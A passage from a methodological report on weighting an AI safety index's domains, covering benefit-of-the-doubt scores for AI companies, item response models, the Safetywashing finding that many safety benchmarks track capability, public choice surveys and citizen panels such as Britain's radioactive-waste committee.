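A company scores below 1 only if another company beats it under the weights most favourable to it, so it can't blame a bad score on unfair weights. Cherchye and colleagues also argue that the weights can be trusted because, if a country does well on one policy goal compared with others, its government probably considers that goal important.

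The method also avoids a problem with units. In one example from Cherchye and colleagues, the United States has 289 patents per million people and $130 in royalties per thousand, while Sweden has 271 patents and $156.60. Sweden leads if an analyst averages the two numbers, but the United States leads if the analyst first converts the royalties into a currency worth twice as much as the dollar. Benefit-of-the-doubt weights adjust to the currency, so the scores stay the same.

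The table applies the method to the Summer 2026 letter grades, using the grade-point values given earlier. All the figures are new calculations.

| Company | Free choice of weights | Free choice, without Anthropic | Each weight between 10 and 30 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | – | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Meta | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
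| Alibaba Cloud | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Z.ai | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Anthropic has the best or joint best grade in every domain. If each company can choose its own weights, every other company therefore scores highest by putting all its weight on the domain where it comes closest to Anthropic. Google DeepMind chooses Risk Assessment, where both have a C+, and scores 1. Z.ai chooses Current Harms, where its C− is worth 1.7 against Anthropic's 2.7, and scores 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63. Its three Fs in other domains do not lower its score. Meta also scores 0.63, using Safety Frameworks, although its published score is 50% higher than Z.ai's.

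The second column gives the scores if Anthropic dropped out of the index. OpenAI would then have the best or joint best grade in every domain, and its C for Current Harms is easier for other companies to approach than Anthropic's B−. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would rise to 0.85 and overtake Meta, without any of the three changing what it does.

### Item response models

Examiners use item response models to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time, from the record of who got what right. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea to AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

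expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 95 percent on one with a slope of 3. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it.

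Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the overlaps let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

How much a benchmark result moves a model's estimated capability depends on the benchmark's slope and on how well its difficulty matches the model, not on a weight that someone has written down. For two benchmarks with the same slope, an unexpectedly good result counts about five times as much where the formula predicted 50 percent as where it predicted 95 percent. This makes sense for measuring ability, since an easy test reveals little about a strong candidate.

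The Epoch index measures what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists its five groups of benchmarks: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A score means little by itself, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this approach as a trade-off, since Epoch can combine many benchmarks but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

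A publisher could build a safety index in the same way, treating each safety practice as an exam question. But the model assumes that one quality lies behind all the results, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue even of capability. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that combines text and images. If a company had excellent whistleblower protection and poor testing, the model would treat the mismatch as noise rather than as a sign of two different qualities. If companies' whistleblower policies bore little relation to the rest of their conduct, the whistleblower indicator would get a shallow slope and barely affect any company's score.

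### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Data-driven weights are riskier still if the data measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score per model. This score, the first principal component, captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking.

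| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives better answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
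| Sycophancy | It is less inclined to repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, which lets a company present a bigger model as a safer one, a practice they call "safetywashing".

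How researchers score a benchmark can matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

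Principal component analysis would turn this pattern into weights that reward capability. If an index combined ETHICS, TruthfulQA and Sycophancy, and only capability linked their results, the correlations in the table would imply weights of about 0.59, 0.59 and −0.55. With the negative weight, a model would lose points for being less sycophantic. An analyst would probably notice and set that weight to zero, but the index would then ignore a safety problem that got worse as models became more capable. An item response model restricted to positive slopes would have much the same effect.

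A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be worth having. People may be safer with a model that has fewer misconceptions, even if more training is what reduced them. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. They argue that a safety index adds little if it mostly repeats a capability ranking, and that the same progress can make a model both more truthful and more useful to someone planning an attack.

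The results are also from 2024, and the models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer systems have overtaken. Developers have since changed how they train models, so these correlations may no longer hold. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. An index publisher could do this for its own benchmarks before using any formula to weight them, testing current models and using the Epoch index as the measure of capability.

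### Stated weights and actual influence

As the European Skills Index showed, an indicator's weight does not determine its influence on the result. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the total. Teaching and administration account for 11 percent each (Paruolo and colleagues print less than 2 percent, but their formula gives one ninth). When staff have similar teaching scores, teaching makes little difference to how their totals compare, whatever its official weight.

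Correlations change an indicator's influence as well. Paruolo and colleagues measure that influence as

S = variance of the total that the indicator predicts / variance of the total

If the indicator and the total have a straight-line relationship, S is the square of their correlation. In the earlier index with two benchmarks and whistleblower protection, equal weights give an S of 0.75 for each benchmark and only 0.21 for whistleblower protection. These shares add up to more than 1 because the benchmarks overlap. To give the three equal influence, the publisher would have to weight whistleblower protection at 49 percent and each benchmark at 26 percent.

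Paruolo and colleagues found gaps between the weights of indicators and their influence in well-known indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11 to 33 percent, but all four had about the same influence. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 percent but only about 9 percent of the influence. It is often impossible to close the gap by changing the weights, because for most of the indices they tried to correct, some weights would have had to be negative.

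The six domains of the AI Safety Index have equal weights, but a new calculation from the letter grades gives Current Harms an S of 0.67, while the others range from 0.89 to 0.98. Information Sharing has the highest value, so a reader could predict the overall ranking almost perfectly from how much each company discloses alone. One likely reason is that reviewers in every domain depend on what companies disclose. With only nine companies, these estimates are imprecise.

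An indicator can be important without influencing the ranking. If every company adopted a vital safeguard, the indicator for it would have no influence, but the publisher would still have good reason to keep it. Measuring influence is most useful for checking what a publisher tells its readers, or whether weights chosen by the public have the intended effect.

### Who controls a formula

Data-driven weights have an advantage in procedural fairness because anyone with the scores and the code can reproduce them, and staff can't quietly raise the weight of a domain in which a favoured company does well. Ho and colleagues published their code, which matters because Google DeepMind funded the work, employs two of the five authors and has models on the scale.

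Staff still choose the formula, and they may know the scores when they do. On the Summer 2026 letter grades, benefit-of-the-doubt weighting puts Z.ai level with Meta, while principal component analysis gives it about half of Meta's score. Staff also choose the data, and adding a benchmark that closely resembles two existing ones would make the first component depend even more on that group.

Few people can contest the choices behind weights derived from data. Someone who thinks 17 percent is too little for Existential Safety can say so and give a reason. But if the publisher replies that the figure comes from the first principal component, the objector needs to know some statistics to continue the argument, even though the disagreement is about how much a catastrophe matters.

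Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting is also harder to justify when an index rates companies rather than governments. *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2008) presents flexible weights as an alternative to the paternalism of fixed ones, particularly in the European Union, where member states may object to a common standard. An elected government can claim that its priorities reflect those of its voters, but an AI company can't make a similar claim about the people its systems could harm, because most of them had no part in setting its priorities. Flexible weights would therefore give the company an influence over its rating that those people lack.

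### Limits that the public could set

The public could set limits on the weights a formula may assign. Cherchye and colleagues point out that experts who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits, such as a minimum for each indicator or a rule that one indicator must count at least as much as another. The same could be true of a citizen panel, which might reasonably insist that no company can reduce the weight of Existential Safety to zero.

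The last column of the table shows the benefit-of-the-doubt scores when every domain must have between 10 and 30 percent of the total weight. Z.ai falls from 0.63 to 0.32 and no longer ties with Meta. The ranking also becomes more stable. If Anthropic left the index, Meta would score 0.58, still ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.43 and Z.ai at 0.40.

The form of the limit on weights greatly affects the scores. Cherchye and colleagues tested several limits, based on experts' average weights, on an index of countries' technological achievement. Poland scored 46 percent when they fixed only the order of importance of the eight indicators, but 4 percent when they required the ratio between any two indicators' contributions to stay within 25 percent of the experts' ratio. South Korea and Singapore both scored 100 percent with free weights, but 18 and 9 percent under the ratio rule.

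These drops are so large because the rule applies to contributions (weight multiplied by score). A country with a very low score on one indicator can keep to the required ratios only by reducing its other contributions. A panel that required every domain to contribute at least 10 percent of a company's score would face a worse version of this problem. Z.ai has an F, worth 0, in three domains, so those domains would contribute 0 at any weight and could never make up 10 percent of a positive score.

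A panel would therefore need to see what each kind of limit does before choosing one. The organiser could demonstrate the limits on invented companies, so that members understand them without knowing which real company each one helps. The panel could also decide whether benchmarks that mostly track capability belong in the index. It could decide, too, whether the publisher should keep the weights fixed for several editions so that one company's departure can't change another's grade.

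## Weights taken from public surveys

A publisher can ask the public for weights, rather than only for limits on a formula. People answer a survey, and an analyst turns their answers into weights. Researchers have done this for well-being, the severity of diseases and the allocation of donated lungs. They have also run choice experiments on AI regulation and AI ethics, but nobody appears to have designed one to weight an AI safety index.

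### Ratings, points and choices

Direct rating is the simplest method. If someone rates external testing 5 out of 5, a clean incident record 4 and whistleblower protection 4, the ratings total 13, so the weights are 38, 31 and 31 percent. Raising one rating doesn't require lowering another, so people can rate everything highly, and those who do end up with almost equal weights.

Respondents can instead divide a fixed number of points, as some expert panels do. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) describes an Italian survey in which newspaper readers divided a sum such as 100 million euros among 11 aspects of well-being. They gave the most to health, then education. Respondents' political orientation and education best explained how they divided the money.

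In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between two described options, and the analyst estimates the weights that best explain their choices. This takes more effort than asking respondents to state weights, but it makes them accept something worse on one dimension in return for something better on another. A weighted average of a company's scores involves the same kind of trade-off, because a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another.

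### How choices become weights

Suppose respondents see pairs of AI developers that differ in three features:

- External testing: outsiders test each model thoroughly before release, or not at all.
- Incident record: no serious incidents in the past year, or two.
- Whistleblower protection: a full policy, or none.

The analyst codes each feature x as 1 at its better level and 0 at its worse level. The model assumes that a developer's value to respondents is a weighted sum of its features:

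V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

The probability that a respondent chooses developer A over developer B then depends on the two values:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

If the values are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and it rises as A's value pulls ahead. The coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ are unknown, and the analyst looks for the ones that fit the answers best. In this invented example, three questions are enough:

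| A is better on | B is better on | Respondents choosing A | What the answers imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Incident record | 60% | β₁ − β₂ = 0.4 |
| Testing | Whistleblower protection | 65% | β₁ − β₃ = 0.6 |
| Testing | Incident record and whistleblower protection | 50% | β₁ − β₂ − β₃ = 0 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B. If 60 percent choose A, the value is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. Only coefficients of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy all three equations. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 50 percent for testing, 30 percent for the incident record and 20 percent for whistleblower protection.

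The model can also predict answers to questions that the survey didn't ask. A developer with thorough testing and a whistleblower policy but two incidents has a value of 1.4, and one with only a clean record has a value of 0.6. The model predicts that about 69 percent of respondents would choose the first.

The third question is essential because the first two give only the differences between the coefficients. Without it, coefficients of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 would fit just as well, giving weights of 40, 32 and 28 percent. A survey in which both developers always have the same number of good features can rank the features but can't determine their weights.

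### What visitors to the Better Life Index chose

The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, compares countries on 11 dimensions of well-being. In the version that Balestra and colleagues studied, visitors rated each dimension from 0 to 5 and saw how countries compared under the resulting weights. Each visitor therefore had full control over their own ranking without having to agree with anyone else.

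By the end of 2017, the site had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 users had shared their weights. Of these users, 41 percent were women, about 58 percent were under 35, and only 10 percent were 55 or older. Balestra and colleagues assume that most were highly educated, though few users reported their education, and they can't tell whether anyone submitted weights twice.

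Users in OECD countries gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction and education, and the least to civic engagement. Users in North America put life satisfaction first. Those in South America gave particular weight to education, jobs and civic engagement, and those in Asia-Pacific to personal safety and work-life balance.

An analysis of 27,242 responses from 2014 found only small differences between the sexes and age groups, after accounting for users' region and the living conditions in their country. A user who rates everything equally gives each dimension 9.1 percent. Men gave income 0.6 percentage points more than women did, and women gave community 0.5 points more than men did. People aged 55 and over gave the environment 1.2 points more than those under 25 did, and work-life balance 1.2 points less. All these characteristics together explained only 1 or 2 percent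 of the variation in weights, so most of the disagreement was between people of the same age, sex and region.

The sliders' starting position may also influence the weights people choose. According to the OECD's *Better Life Index* page, every dimension has started at 5, the midpoint of the scale, since an update in 2025. A visitor who changes nothing gets equal weights, and one who moves a single slider implicitly accepts the default for the rest.

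### Which of two people is healthier

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. To add up the effects of conditions such as blindness and back pain, its researchers give each one a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. A year with a condition weighted at 0.2 counts as 0.2 years of healthy life lost. In the 1990s health professionals supplied these weights. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon and colleagues, 2012) took them from lay people instead.

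Interviewers questioned 13,902 people, face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people answered a web survey that was open to anyone. Respondents compared short descriptions of two people with different conditions and said which person was healthier overall. The researchers placed 220 conditions on one scale using a model closely related to the choice model above.

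Comparing two sick people shows who is worse off but not how close either condition is to death. Some web respondents therefore also compared health programmes. Suppose people split evenly between a programme that prevents 1,000 deaths and one that prevents 5,000 cases of a lasting illness. Put simply, the illness then has a weight of 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2.

Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The new weights correlated at only 0.70 with the professionals' older ones, and many mild conditions now counted for less. The method had changed along with the respondents, so this doesn't show how far lay people and professionals disagree. A later round added 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Salomon and colleagues report in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013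 study* (2015) that the weights for conditions in both rounds correlated at 0.99.

This agreement among people with very different lives is the best evidence that surveys can produce stable weights. It may not carry over to AI safety indices, because most people know what it is like to be ill but few have ever read a company's whistleblower policy. The researchers also chose the survey question without public input, asking who was healthier rather than who had the worse life.

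### Setting priorities for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network writes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. In 2020 it was designing a composite score to decide which patient is offered a donated lung. Its lung committee built scales that turned clinical data into points for each attribute. To help set each attribute's weight, the network invited patients, professionals and the general public to compare the attributes in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process.

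Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that 196 people took part and spent eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 percent and patients 31 percent. The patient share was larger than usual because the network had sought patients out. Alcorn reminded the committee that this was "not a public opinion survey".

The groups differed most about patients who had previously donated an organ. Staff of organ recovery organisations ranked these patients first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only transplant hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. The existing lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, but public participants nearly reversed this, giving urgency 36 percent and survival 64 percent.

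The table shows weights in percent. The community's figures give six groups of participants equal influence.

| Attribute | Old policy, estimated | Community, 2020 | Committee, October 2020 | Committee, final exercise | Adopted score, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 18 | 10 | 17 | 15 |
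| Patient under 18 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 31 | 20 |
| Prior living donor | – | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Efficient placement | 81 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

(The printed figures add up to 98 for the community and 91 for the committee in October 2020, so small differences between those columns mean little.)

The network consulted the public but kept the decision. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for October 15 states that the committee would use the results to "inform development" of the score. By October 21, according to OPTN (2020), the committee had compared the community's weights with its own and with existing policy, and was preparing to repeat the exercise itself. In its final round, the committee raised the weight of hard-to-match biology almost to the community's figure but moved further from the community on prior living donors. Overall, its weights came no closer to the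 community's.

The committee then requested computer simulations of four sets of weights, which OPTN (2021) lists. Three of the four gave urgency and survival equal weight, as does the adopted score. The community had weighted them almost equally. The adopted weights differ from the community's by a total of 24 points across all six attributes, compared with 38 for the committee's final exercise.

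This is consistent with the public having had some influence but doesn't prove it, since the simulations could have led the committee to the same result. According to Valapour, setting the weights also involved multiple rounds of revealed preference analysis, which estimates the priorities implied by past allocation decisions. The clearest common ground was the demand that distance should matter much less, which the committee already agreed with.

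The public's influence is harder to trace for kidneys. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports on a similar exercise held that winter, but the network had not adopted a kidney score by the start of 2025. Alcorn later wrote that the network adjusted the exercise and its role in policy after each round.

### Choice experiments on AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on AI regulation. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of proposed rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international.

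Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim. A new calculation that excludes those pairs suggests that respondents chose the safety proposal over the innovation one about 60 percent of the time.

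Some countries differed from the average. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant, and respondents preferred national rules. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. In every country, respondents chose between safety and something else, so the experiment can't show how much weight a safety index should give testing relative to whistleblower protection.

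Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, come closer to weighting the parts of an index. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose 11 times between two AI systems, each designed to respect four of 11 ethical principles. These were the coefficients for some of the principles:

- Privacy: 0.226
- Justice and fairness: 0.176
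- Transparency: 0.155
- Non-maleficence, meaning avoiding harm: 0.144
- Responsibility: 0.124
- Sustainability: 0.016
- Solidarity: 0, the baseline for the others

With these coefficients, about 56 percent of people should choose a system that respects privacy over an otherwise identical one that respects solidarity. The coefficient for avoiding harm also depended on the system's use, roughly doubling for medical treatment and falling by almost two-thirds for assessing a bank loan.

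An index publisher could not simply turn these coefficients into weights. Both systems always had four principles, so the answers reveal only the differences between coefficients. Dividing each of the 11 coefficients by their sum would give privacy 19 percent and solidarity 0 percent. Adding 0.1 to every coefficient first would leave the predicted choices unchanged, but would give privacy 14 percent and solidarity 4 percent. Carroll and colleagues wanted to tell designers which principles users value most, and the experiment is adequate for that. A survey for an index would also have to vary the number of good features in each system.

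### Wording and the range of levels

Changing the wording of a description can change the weight given to the same thing. When the researchers on the disease study rewrote their description of complete hearing loss, its disability weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215, so an analyst would now count a year of it as more than six times as bad.

Surveys about AI are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Whistleblower protection sounds better if the description mentions a disaster that an employee could have prevented, and worse if it mentions leaked trade secrets. Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with a balanced account of benefits and risks, and described the options in parallel phrases of similar length. A publisher could do the same and then give different wordings to random halves of the sample. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters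 in the United States, also checks whether preferences change with the question wording. Such tests show how much a weight depends on the wording, but someone still has to choose the final version.

Another difficulty is that an attribute's weight depends on the range of levels compared. In the lung project, the analysts estimated that existing policy gave proximity a weight of 81 percent by comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that with less extreme distances the weight was far lower, though still the largest. If every mile counted equally, a range of 500 miles would reduce the weight to about 33 percent.

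The same thing would happen in the invented AI survey if the worse incident record had ten serious incidents instead of two. Assuming each incident matters equally to respondents, the coefficient would rise from 0.6 to 3.0 and the weight of the incident record from 30 to 68 percent, even though respondents would be no more worried about any single incident than before.

The publisher can largely solve this by choosing a range that covers real companies and scoring them on the same range that respondents saw. A company with two incidents would then lose a fifth of the 68 percent, or about 14 points. That is 60 percent of what it would lose for having no external testing, the same ratio as in the original survey. The error comes from applying the 68 percent to a scale on which two incidents already earn a zero.

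### Unsettled views of unfamiliar practices

Some respondents may have no opinion until they are surveyed. When Carroll and colleagues sorted participants by their answers, the largest group, 47 percent, showed almost no preference among the principles except a slight one for responsibility. They call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who found the descriptions too vague or clicked at random would have produced much the same pattern.

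The overall model also predicted choices poorly. A new calculation from its published fit shows that it typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 51 percent, barely better than chance. This noise need not bias the average, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but even a precise average is not very meaningful if half the respondents had no view.

Researchers can measure part of this problem by repeating a question later in the survey or by offering "I can't choose" as an answer. They can also check whether people's priorities change as they learn more. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered an experiment on AI traffic management that does this. Respondents rate the importance of three policy objectives before and after facing choices that involve safety and data collection, while a control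 group reads only a neutral description.

Better information helps respondents less when the question requires specialist knowledge. Someone choosing between a developer with external testing and one with whistleblower protection has to guess which practice prevents more harm, and the analyst can't later separate that guess from the person's values. As with risk thresholds, the publisher could split the task. The public would compare harms, such as a leak of private data and a given risk of mass deaths, and specialists would estimate how much each practice reduces each harm.

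### Volunteers and samples

Having many volunteers doesn't make a survey representative. The Better Life Index had 130,000, and its users were still disproportionately young and male. Frustrated by the lack of representative data, Resce and Maynard (2018), in *What matters most to people around the world?*, took priorities for the index from Twitter, whose users are also self-selected.

Reweighting answers doesn't always make a survey sample more representative. Balestra and colleagues decided against giving women's answers extra weight to match their share of the population. They point out that in a country where women are more educated than men, this correction could make the respondents even less typical in education.

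Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If such people were also the most likely to volunteer to set weights on an AI index's website, the published weights could understate how much the wider public cares about safety.

Better sampling can reduce this problem more than it can reduce the others. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited at least 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education, but drew them from online panels that people choose to join. A random sample from a population register would be better, though people could still refuse to answer. Even a random sample would not fix bad wording or give respondents a say in which features the survey includes.

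### Importance and exchange rates

People can sincerely call something important and still be unwilling to give up much for it. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 47 percent of 2,036 Americans surveyed by Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, supported international cooperation on AI. Support fell to 34 percent when cooperation would require the United States to give up some control.

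Kovacic distinguishes between weights as the relative importance of dimensions and weights as trade-offs between them. In a weighted average, weights always act as trade-offs, even if the people who supplied them meant importance. If external testing has a weight of 50 percent and whistleblower protection 20 percent, a company that raises its whistleblower protection score from 0 to 100 can let its testing score fall by 40 points and keep the same total. A survey respondent who rates testing 5 and whistleblower protection 4 does not agree to that exchange by doing so.

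Choice experiments deal with this objection better than ratings do, because respondents must accept one loss to avoid another in every answer. They can also identify respondents who refuse a particular trade-off altogether. If someone always rejects a developer whose product has killed a person, however good the developer's testing is, a larger weight for incidents describes that view poorly. The analyst can look for such respondents, and the publisher can then add a rule that caps the grade of any company with a fatal incident.

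## Weights set by citizen panels

Members of a citizen panel have several days to learn what a policy such as whistleblower protection does, question specialists and hear why other members disagree, while survey respondents have a few minutes to decide how much it matters. Panels and similar forums have worked on radioactive waste, freight routes and river catchments, though in several of these cases lay people had less control over the weights than the word "jury" suggests. No such forum appears to have set the weights of an AI safety index.

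### From the lottery to the published weights

The organiser first specifies which dimensions need weights, how long the weights will apply and what the publisher will do with them. In *Citizen Juries an overview*, the Victorian Local Governance Association (VLGA) tells Australian councils to be clear about what they will do with a jury's recommendations and to respond to them publicly, with reasons. The organiser also has to decide whether the panel may add a missing dimension, such as jobs.

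Recruitment usually takes two draws. The organiser invites people at thousands of randomly chosen addresses and asks those who accept for their age, sex, region and education. A second lottery then fills quotas that match the population, so if a quarter of adults are over 65, a panel of 48 includes 12 people over 65. This method, called a stratified lottery, corrects for differences in who accepts, but only on the traits the organiser asks about. If people who worry about AI are keener to attend, the panel will contain too many of them unless there is also a quota for attitudes to AI.

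The next step is to prepare the briefing material and choose the witnesses. An organiser can let companies, campaigners and sceptics comment on the draft briefing and nominate specialists, and can let the panel call its own witnesses. Members then discuss the dimensions in small groups, where facilitators make sure everyone speaks.

Each member writes down weights privately, so that nobody has to contradict a confident neighbour in public. Software turns the weights into a ranking and shows how widely members differ. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, the result indicates what people should choose if they are consistent with their stated preferences. A surprising ranking is useful because a member who dislikes it may find that they misjudged a weight or care about something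 the dimensions miss.

Panel members discuss their largest disagreements and revise their weights. The publisher then combines the revised weights using a rule chosen in advance and publishes the first and final weights, the reasons for them and any dissent.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting bases each dimension's weight on the value of moving it from its worst to its best level. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* calls this a critical element of the method, because a weight should reflect how far apart the best and worst options are as well as how much people care.

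Suppose a panel has to weight two dimensions of an AI safety index:

- Testing runs from no outside testing to independent testing of every model before release.
- Governance runs from no protection for whistleblowers to a full policy with an independent complaints channel.

A member imagines a company at the worst level on both and decides which one to improve first. She picks testing, so that swing gets 100 points. She then judges the governance swing to be worth 60 points by comparison. Her weights are

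testing = 100 / (100 + 60) = 62.5 percent

governance = 60 / (100 + 60) = 37.5 percent

The table applies them to two invented companies, along with the weights of another member who gives governance 70 points.

| Company | Testing score | Governance score | Total if governance gets 60 points | Total if governance gets 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 59.4 | 60.3 |

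The two members nearly agree, but they rank the companies in opposite orders. The companies tie when governance gets about 67 points. Once members see this, they can think harder about that one comparison, or conclude that the index shouldn't separate A from B.

As in a choice experiment, the weights are valid only for the range of levels that people saw. Suppose every company later starts some outside testing, and the publisher moves the bottom of the testing scale halfway up. If both halves of the old scale were equally valuable to a panel member, her testing swing falls from 100 points to 50, while governance stays at 60. The weight of testing should then fall from 62.5 to 45.5 percent, even though her preferences haven't changed. A publisher that reuses a panel's weights for several editions therefore has to keep the ends of each scale fixed.

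### Radioactive waste in the United Kingdom

The best-documented precedent is the work of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM). In 1997 the British government rejected a plan for an underground laboratory at Sellafield, the country's main nuclear site, which left it without a long-term policy for its most dangerous waste. It set up CoRWM in 2003 to recommend a solution that would be safe and inspire public confidence. The members included an economist, nuclear consultants and a former chair of Greenpeace UK. The committee's work took about two and a half years and cost a few million pounds, according to *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks* (Dietz and Morton, 2009). Morton was one of the consultants who helped run the weighting.

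The committee recruited four citizen panels to mirror the population of northern England, southern England, Scotland and Wales. Each panel had 12 to 16 members (Espejo 2006, *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes*). The committee also sent out a discussion guide, to which 568 groups responded, and ran a project in 15 schools that collected the views of more than 1,300 young people.

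CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) reports that the public and interested organisations helped to draw up 11 main criteria, with 27 sub-criteria. Specialists scored 14 ways of storing or burying the waste. The committee's own members then set the weights by swing weighting, in meetings open to the public.

The panels' weights therefore did not go into the main calculation. Committee members used them to inform their own judgements, along with weights from the schools, the discussion groups and organisations such as environmental charities. They also used the most extreme public views to set the limits of a sensitivity analysis. The table shows the committee's weights for high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, and the weights it used to test the views of environmental and other non-governmental organisations.

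| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Weight in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Implementability | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity, such as noise and traffic | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

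Burying the waste deep underground still came first in the test, though a form of storage came extremely close. The test was harsher than a change of weights alone, because the committee had also lowered some of the scores for burial. For uranium, small changes to the weights for flexibility and future generations would have put storage first. Even when two decisions use the same criteria, the choice of who sets the weights can be crucial to only one of them.

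CoRWM calls its weights "largely consistent" with many of the views it received, but the discussion groups ranked the environment first, whereas the committee ranked it sixth. Committee members were judging how much the options differed on each criterion, while the questions in the discussion guide were about the criteria's relative importance. The lower ranking therefore does not necessarily mean that members cared less about the environment.

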